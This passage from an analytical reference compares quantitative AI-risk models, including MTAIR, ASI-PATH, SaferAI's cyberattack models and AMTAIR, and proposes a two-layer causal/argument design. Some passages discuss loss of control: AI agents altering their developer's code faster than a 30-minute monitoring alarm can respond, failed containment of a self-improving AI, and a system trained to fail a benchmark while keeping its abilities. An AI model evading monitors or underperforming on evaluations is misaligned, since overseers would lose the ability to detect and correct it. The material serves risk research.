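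MTAIR doesn't supply the most important number, which is the grant's effect on the first condition. The model has a node for how investment affects when the research is ready, but the team was especially unsure how to estimate how long such research takes. The team also considered the model's links between the success of safety research and the behaviour of HLMI only approximate. Data on past grants might not help much. Funders tend to choose projects that already look promising, so well-funded research could succeed more often even if the money made no difference.

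The team asked researchers to explain how their work would reduce risk and wrote an imaginary example of the kind of answer it wanted. The project in the example had a 5% chance of producing a usable method within five years and a 10% chance within twenty. Additional resources raised those chances to 20% and 30%. A funder could use figures like these because they compare the project's chances with and without the extra resources.

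Other effects of a grant are harder to include. The research might help people build more capable AI, bringing HLMI closer. If this lowered the chance of being ready in time from 40% to 35%, it would cancel half the benefit in the example. A project that falls short of its goal might still help others, but the model has no good way to represent partial success. Transparency research, which tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable, could help several approaches at once, but in the model most approaches have separate routes to success. IDA may also solve only part of the problem, because a system trained on a good objective can still learn a different one.

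The model leaves out some policies. Its safety part doesn't include humanity coordinating never to build HLMI, so a user can't compare a permanent ban with more research. The model does include a temporary delay, but the backwards arrow from timeline to breakthroughs can give the delay a false benefit.

Other ways of assessing AI risk have similar gaps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that analyses of catastrophic risk are hard to use directly to rank safety measures, set risk thresholds or weigh policies against each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts how severe each risk was but not how well anyone could reduce it. A severe risk that nobody can reduce may deserve less money than a moderate one that is easy to reduce.

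### Uses without numbers

The team recognised in 2021 that the conceptual map might be more valuable than the numbers. One reader called the posts underrated and hoped the finished model would be like a wiki and textbook combined, but better organised. The same reader thought the posts got less attention because they were long and dense and made no controversial new claims. Another wanted to read the full graph but couldn't find a legible copy in the posts or the summary report.

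The map did prompt some useful work. A researcher answered the team's request by describing their research on making brain-like AI safe. They explained which path to HLMI it assumed and what would count as success, but gave no probabilities. The researcher thought people should prepare for both brain-like AI and systems like today's, so the exact odds might not affect the decision. A team member concluded from the reply that calendar time is not always the best measure of whether research will be ready, and that a project can be worth funding even if its assumptions are not the most likely ones. A later reader, who was writing a long analysis of transparency research, planned to refer to the team's discussion of that topic.

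Pages linking to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* include two introductory texts on AI safety and the 2021 annual report of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. People therefore read the work or pointed others to it, but there seems to be no public record of a funder or government choosing differently because of MTAIR. Such influence could have been private, as it often is with forecasting research, but no one has shown that the project succeeded as a decision tool.

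### An alternative to probability

Some of the difficulty may come from asking for probabilities at all. Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argued in a May 2026 brief that probability handles randomness well but ignorance badly. Lohn recommended two other measures: "Belief," which is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and "Plausibility," which is what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence against it.

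Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. The Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has one. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. If asked for a probability, they might say 1/3, based on the sides they have seen, but that number doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

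For AI risk, Lohn suggests dividing an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which together add up to 1. The probability is then:

p = C / (C + N)

This can change what a disagreement seems to be about. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started with a probability of catastrophe of about 0.1%, and the concerned participants with about 25%. In principle, both groups could have had a Belief in catastrophe of 0.05%. The sceptics would arrive at 0.1% if they were also 49.95% certain that there would be no catastrophe, and the concerned group would arrive at 25% if they were only 0.15% certain of that. The groups would then disagree about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they didn't know. Lohn thought they probably disagreed about the evidence for it as well, but nobody had asked the questions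 needed to find out.

The brief advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers can greatly change the result of combining experts' estimates. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they represent belief that there will be no catastrophe, a standard rule gives only about 4%.

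Lohn concedes that different rules for combining evidence can give different and sometimes strange results, and that analysts have had less practice with the measures from Dempster-Shafer theory than with probability. These measures would still be useful for a node such as the hard paths hypothesis, because a 50% probability could mean either that the evidence is balanced or that there is hardly any. The MTAIR team had also considered Dempster-Shafer theory.

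The extra questions would help less with choosing a policy. Suppose a precaution does as much harm as a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the Belief in catastrophe is 0.05% and the Plausibility is nearly 100%, the decision-maker still needs a rule for choosing between those extremes. They also need a causal estimate of how much the precaution would reduce the risk.

### The six tasks compared

| Task | What the model needs | What MTAIR provides |
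|---|---|---|
| Locating disagreement | Nodes that everyone understands in the same way, with arrows of any kind | Most of this, although some nodes are ambiguous and unpublished views are often missing |
| Forecasting | A complete set of probabilities, with arrows in either direction | A usable structure with some missing arrows, but no published set of numbers |
| Sensitivity analysis | Numbers, realistic ranges, and labels for what people can change | The inputs to vary, but no published ranges or labels |
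| Value of information | Evidential arrows for what people might learn, causal arrows for what they might do, and a value for each outcome | Both kinds of arrow, unmarked, and no values for outcomes |
| Updating on events | Nodes for observable events, and a way to reason backwards from them | Few precisely defined events, and no automatic backwards reasoning |
| Comparing policies | Causal arrows all the way from the decision to the outcome | Some causal arrows, but only approximate links from safety research to HLMI and no estimate of what funding would change |

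## Can arguments and causes be kept apart in one model?

To compare policies, analysts need to know which arrows are causal, and MTAIR's diagrams don't mark them. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to leave out arguments and draw only events, their causes, and the choices that affect them. Barrett and Baum (2016) came close to this in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, five years before MTAIR's first posts. Their model, ASI-PATH, covers ways a self-improving AI could become an artificial superintelligence, significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, and cause a global catastrophe. SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), take a similar approach.

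Valentin Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, instead starts from written arguments about AI risk. Meyer built AMTAIR, which uses language models to turn these arguments into Bayesian networks.

| | ASI-PATH | SaferAI's cyber models | AMTAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a node means | An event, a condition or an intervention | Success at one step of an attack, a quantity such as the number of attackers, or an AI system's benchmark score | Any variable that a language model finds in the text |
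| What an arrow means | One event or choice influences another (plain lines link failures to their causes) | One probability depends on another | One thing causes another, according to the language model's reading of the author |
| Where the numbers come from | It has none | Data on past attacks, experts and language models | The author's words, plus default values for gaps |
| What the builders tested | Nothing | Whether language models and human experts agree about one attack | Whether the output resembles the work of two human readers |

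### Events, steps and interventions

ASI-PATH combines influence diagrams with fault trees, which engineers use to study accidents at facilities such as nuclear power plants. A fault tree starts with a disaster and works backwards, through AND and OR gates, to the events that could combine to cause it. In ASI-PATH, a catastrophe requires six conditions, including that people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself and that attempts to contain it fail. Black boxes represent five interventions, such as review boards for risky research, with arrows from each box to the events it could affect. Barrett and Baum drew a separate arrow for each event because the same intervention may work better in some places than in others. Encouraging safety research has 30 of these arrows.

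One of the six conditions, "Superintelligence from AI takeoff is possible", is a general hypothesis rather than an event, and no intervention in the diagrams has an arrow to it. Barrett and Baum also didn't know how some of the conditions combine, so they labelled those gates "AND/OR?". One such gate covers the safety measures that developers build in before the AI starts to improve itself and those they take while it improves. The gate is AND if either kind of measure is enough to keep the AI's goals safe, because both must then fail before the goals are unsafe. It is OR if the AI needs both kinds, because the failure of either then makes the goals unsafe.

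Suppose that the first kind of measure fails 50% of the time and the second 80%, independently. The chance of unsafe goals is then 40% with an AND gate and 90% with an OR gate. A grant that lowers the first failure rate to 40% would reduce that chance by eight percentage points with the AND gate but only two with the OR gate. The grant's value depends heavily on which gate is right, but funding can't change the gate. Barrett and Baum suggested giving each version a probability. That probability would represent the modellers' ignorance about which gate is right, unlike the failure rates, which describe something that might happen.

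The method behind SaferAI's models follows "a chronological or causal logic rather than an argumentative logic", according to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They contrast it with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Each cyber model calculates the expected damage per year:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

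The steps of an attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access to a network or moving between computers inside it. The model includes only steps that an attacker must complete, so the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1 succeeds, B) × …

B is the hardest task that the attacker's AI system can solve on a benchmark. The formula needs only one probability per step for each value of B. But the network can't give, for example, the chance that one step succeeded given that another did, because nobody has estimated what happens after a failure. Murray and colleagues accept this limit because they want only the overall chance of success.

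Even these models contain an evidential arrow where AI enters. A benchmark score is a sign of abilities that help people break into networks, but solving the benchmark tasks doesn't itself help them do so. If a developer trained a system to fail the benchmark but left its other abilities unchanged, the risk model would predict less damage, even though attackers would be as dangerous as before. Adding a separate node for the system's abilities, with one arrow to the score and others to the attack steps, would solve this problem.

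The team estimated the risk without AI from data on past attacks, and experts checked the figures. To estimate the effect of AI, it used its panel of human experts for one scenario and language models playing five different experts for the rest. The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage fell in the other two, which were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The decrease was partly an artefact, because the language models often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the most expensive outcomes.

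In the scenario that both human experts and language models estimated, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language models' estimate. The other eight risk models may therefore understate the danger. This comparison measures agreement and doesn't show who is right. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

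### From prose to a causal graph

AMTAIR asks a language model to find the variables and links in a text, then asks for probabilities. It records the links in a version of Argdown, a notation for argument maps. In an argument map, an indented line with a plus sign is a reason to believe the line above it, but AMTAIR's instructions redefine it as a cause of what that line describes.

That change matters for arguments like MTAIR's. Someone might write, "HLMI will probably arrive soon, so few breakthroughs can remain." This sentence gives a reason for a belief, but AMTAIR's format has no arrow for reasons. The language model must leave the link out, guess at a cause behind it, or record the inference as a cause. *Discussion*, the thesis chapter on AMTAIR's limits, notes that the system can have difficulty distinguishing a claim that supports another from one that merely relates to it, often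 because the original text is unclear. The chapter also lists tests with circular, contradictory and misleading arguments as future work.

Meyer applied the system to Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and obtained a network with 23 nodes and 29 arrows. The excerpt in *AMTAIR*, the chapter on the system's design, contains inconsistent probabilities. It gives a 20.8% chance that humanity loses power to AI, a 95% chance of existential catastrophe if that happens, and no chance otherwise. Those figures imply about a 20% chance of catastrophe, but the excerpt gives 5%.

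A small test example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass has a similar fault. The conditional probabilities imply that the sprinkler is on 32% of the time and the grass is wet about 45% of the time. The table of results has almost exactly these two figures, but swapped. Both errors are easy to correct, and a program could detect them, but they show that a plausible-looking network can contain inconsistent numbers.

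To check AMTAIR, two people independently did the same job by hand. On a paper about how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk, they agreed almost perfectly on the main variables and links, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Each person spent four to six hours on the paper, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. Meyer left a full comparison for future work. Both people were looking for causal links in the same format, so their agreement can't show whether the author meant those links as causes or as reasons.

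Meyer also considers a policy that would require AI developers to obtain a safety certificate. It might reduce the chance that they deploy a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, which would lower the risk of catastrophe from 5% to about 1.2%. This is the right kind of calculation, because a rule about deployment acts on an event. But Meyer assumes the effect of certification, and the resulting risk would be much higher if the starting risk were the 20% that the excerpt implies.

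### Loss of control without a chain of steps

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the September 2026 report on a workshop with 22 experts, describes two main strengths of Bayesian networks. Modellers can use them to show causal structure, such as how later stages of an attack depend on earlier ones, and to update estimates as new evidence arrives. A network shows causal structure only if the modellers draw every arrow from cause to effect.

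The limits listed in the workshop report include three that MTAIR also faced: feedback loops, fast-growing tables, and the difficulty of getting good numbers from experts. Most current risk models avoid some of this work by assuming that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being able to do each. The chance that it can do both is 25% if the abilities are independent, but 50% if they always occur together. Ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be related. SaferAI's benchmark node helps represent these relationships, because a high score raises the chances of several steps at once.

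Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, raise a more basic objection. They consider AI agents that work inside the company developing them and can change its code and infrastructure. Control is lost when people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop those changes in time to prevent serious harm. While SaferAI had a standard catalogue of steps and decades of data for cyberattacks, loss of control has no accepted list of steps, no catastrophe has happened, and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are too immature to provide the inputs. Jakub Krys, one of the paper's four authors, is himself from SaferAI.

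They also argue that fault trees identify parts that can fail, but danger can arise even when every part works as designed. For example, a monitoring system might reliably raise the alarm within 30 minutes, which is too late if an AI agent can do serious damage in five. Control might also erode gradually, without any initiating event.

Carlucci and colleagues instead applied three methods from safety engineering to an imaginary AI company reconstructed from public documents. The methods cover who controls what, what information they receive, and how everyday practice can drift. The documents named someone with authority to expand the use of an AI system, but nobody with authority to cut it back. A real company may have such a person without disclosing it. The analysis produced no probabilities, and the authors acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have found a different set of hazards.

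The objection is strong against precise probabilities for loss of control but weaker against causal models in general, because the story of the late alarm is itself causal. A graph could include the time until the alarm and the time until the damage, and modelers could compare the two without assuming that any part had failed. They could then estimate how much a faster alarm would help. Gradual erosion is harder to include, and MTAIR's yes-or-no nodes for slow catastrophes are poorly suited to it.

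### A causal layer and an argument layer

Leaving arguments out of a model, as SaferAI mostly did, works best when there is plenty of data about the causes. But people who disagree about HLMI need a place for their arguments, and a model with two layers could provide one. This two-layer design is original to this reference, and nobody has built or tested it.

The causal layer contains events, quantities and choices, and all its arrows are causal. The argument layer contains general hypotheses, the evidence for them, and the weights on different methods. It determines how likely each possible set of arrows and numbers in the causal layer is to be correct. A policy can change things only in the causal layer.

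Let M be one version of the causal layer and e the evidence so far. The forecast under a policy is then:

P(outcome | e, do(policy)) = Σ P(M | e) × P(outcome | M, do(policy))

The sum covers all the versions under consideration. The policy appears only in the second factor, so adopting it doesn't change how much anyone believes each version. News does change this. After news n, the weight on each version becomes:

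P(M | e, n) = P(M | e) × P(n | M) / P(n | e)

The outcome's probability within each version may change too, since the news describes something in the causal layer.

As an invented example, suppose a model has two versions, each with a 50% credence. In the first, small gains in intelligence are easy around high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the chance of a short timeline is 60%, and the chance of an intelligence explosion is 50%. In the second, such gains are hard, the chance of a short timeline is 30%, and the chance of an explosion is 10%. Within each version, the timeline doesn't affect the chance of an explosion. In both, safety research has a 30% chance of being ready in time if the timeline is short and a 60% chance if it is long. A catastrophe happens if there is an explosion and the research isn't ready.

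| What happens | Credence that gains are easy | Chance of an explosion | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 50% | 30% | 17% |
| News that the timeline is short | 67% | 37% | 26% |
| News that the timeline is long | 36% | 25% | 10% |
| A policy that makes the timeline long | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| News that the timeline is short, then a policy that makes it long | 67% | 37% | 15% |

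A short timeline is bad news for two reasons. It leaves less time for research, and it suggests that gains are easy, which makes an explosion more likely. A policy of delay provides more time but doesn't make gains any harder. It therefore reduces the risk to 12%, whereas someone who treated the delay like news of a long timeline would expect 10%. They would be making the same mistake as someone who thought a delay increased the number of breakthroughs still needed.

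In the last row, people learn that HLMI is on course to arrive early, and governments then delay it. The earlier news is still relevant after the delay, so the risk is higher than under the same policy without the news. To represent this, the causal layer needs one node for when HLMI would arrive on the present course and another for when it actually arrives.

The argument layer would contain the parts of the other models that don't describe events, including ASI-PATH's "AND/OR?" gates, its claim that superintelligence is possible, and MTAIR's hard paths hypothesis. SaferAI's benchmark score would be evidence of an AI system's abilities, and only the abilities would affect attacks.

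A grant to study the brain is a choice in the causal layer, and its result is evidence that may change the credences in the argument layer. Other people's beliefs belong in the causal layer when they can affect events. For example, officials who think HLMI is near may join a race to build it. The analyst's own credence that HLMI is near belongs in the argument layer, even if it equals the officials' credence.

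The two layers could be parts of one Bayesian network, with arrows from each hypothesis to the events and evidence it would help explain. The label on each node and the rule about policies separate the layers. In Analytica, the modellers would also have to write formulas for updating the hypotheses, as the MTAIR team did for its analogies.

### Problems with the two layers

Some disputes, such as whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea, don't fit this design well. That question can't go in the causal layer, because an idea's coherence isn't an event in the world. A modeler could use the argument layer to weigh two versions of the causal layer, one with a single level of intelligence and the other with separate abilities such as programming, planning and persuasion. But someone who rejects the idea of general intelligence may regard the first version as meaningless rather than improbable.

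The two versions can still be compared if both predict the same outcome, such as people losing the ability to shut AI systems down. Comparing them on the arrival of HLMI is harder, because the second version might have no single date for it. The people involved would first have to agree on outcomes they can describe without the disputed term.

Experts may also disagree about what causes what. In principle, the argument layer can weight each expert's graph, but there are 29,281 acyclic graphs for only five variables. Modellers could consider only a few of them, and might leave out the right one. As with the two graphs that fitted the same 1,000 futures, more data wouldn't always help them choose. The argument layer would also have MTAIR's problems with likelihoods and overlapping evidence.

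Labelling would also take a lot of work, because somebody has to decide whether each arrow is causal. At ten minutes an arrow, the 29 arrows in AMTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument would take one person almost five hours. MTAIR's ambiguous nodes would take longer, because a node that mixes a finding with a conclusion has to be split in two first. Users could save time by starting with the arrows between a particular decision and the outcome they care about. A language model could suggest labels, but people would need to check them, because AMTAIR has difficulty telling support from other relations.

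### Averaging over whole models

Modellers could instead build several complete models and average their results. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes using Bayesian networks to set limits on acceptable risk, leaves open whether one large network or several smaller ones would be better. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* were moving towards a consensus that the field will need several models. One reason is that different questions need different models. A model used to judge whether a risk has crossed a threshold must be clear about what happens near that threshold, while one used to choose between precautions must get the causes right.

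Averaging whole models also keeps each expert's views together. SaferAI already does this with numbers by taking all the estimates in each simulation run from one expert, which avoids the artificial mixtures of reviewers in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Each expert's model could also have a different graph, so the experts wouldn't all have to use Carlsmith's six steps.

The difficulty is choosing the weights. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points to Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. But these models, like MTAIR's forecasting methods, have no direct track record, so the weights would have to come from judgement, or from predictions about smaller events, such as the number of cyberattacks next year.

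For some decisions, the weights may not matter. The workshop report suggests that agreement about which precaution works best can be more useful than accurate estimates of the risk. Suppose that in one model, licensing AI developers would lower the risk from 20% to 14%, and a delay would lower it to 17%. In another, licensing would lower the risk from 2% to 1.2%, and a delay would lower it to 1.6%. The initial risk estimates differ by a factor of ten, but licensing is the better choice in both models. This is reassuring only if the two rankings are independent. If both models rely on the same estimate of how well licensing works, their agreement adds little.

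An average can also hide a disagreement about whether a policy helps or harms. In one model, public warnings about AI might make governments more cautious and lower the risk from 20% to 12%. In another, they might convince governments that AI is powerful enough to race for, raising the risk from 10% to 14%. With equal weights, the average risk falls from 15% to 13%, a small benefit that neither model predicts. People deciding whether to issue the warnings should see both results and try to find out which response is more likely.

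Averaging over models resembles the two-layer design, with the argument layer reduced to a single weight for each model. It takes less work, but it hides the reasons for the weights, and each model still needs causal arrows for questions about policy. If a model with half the weight overstates the benefit of a delay by eight percentage points, that error adds four points to the average.
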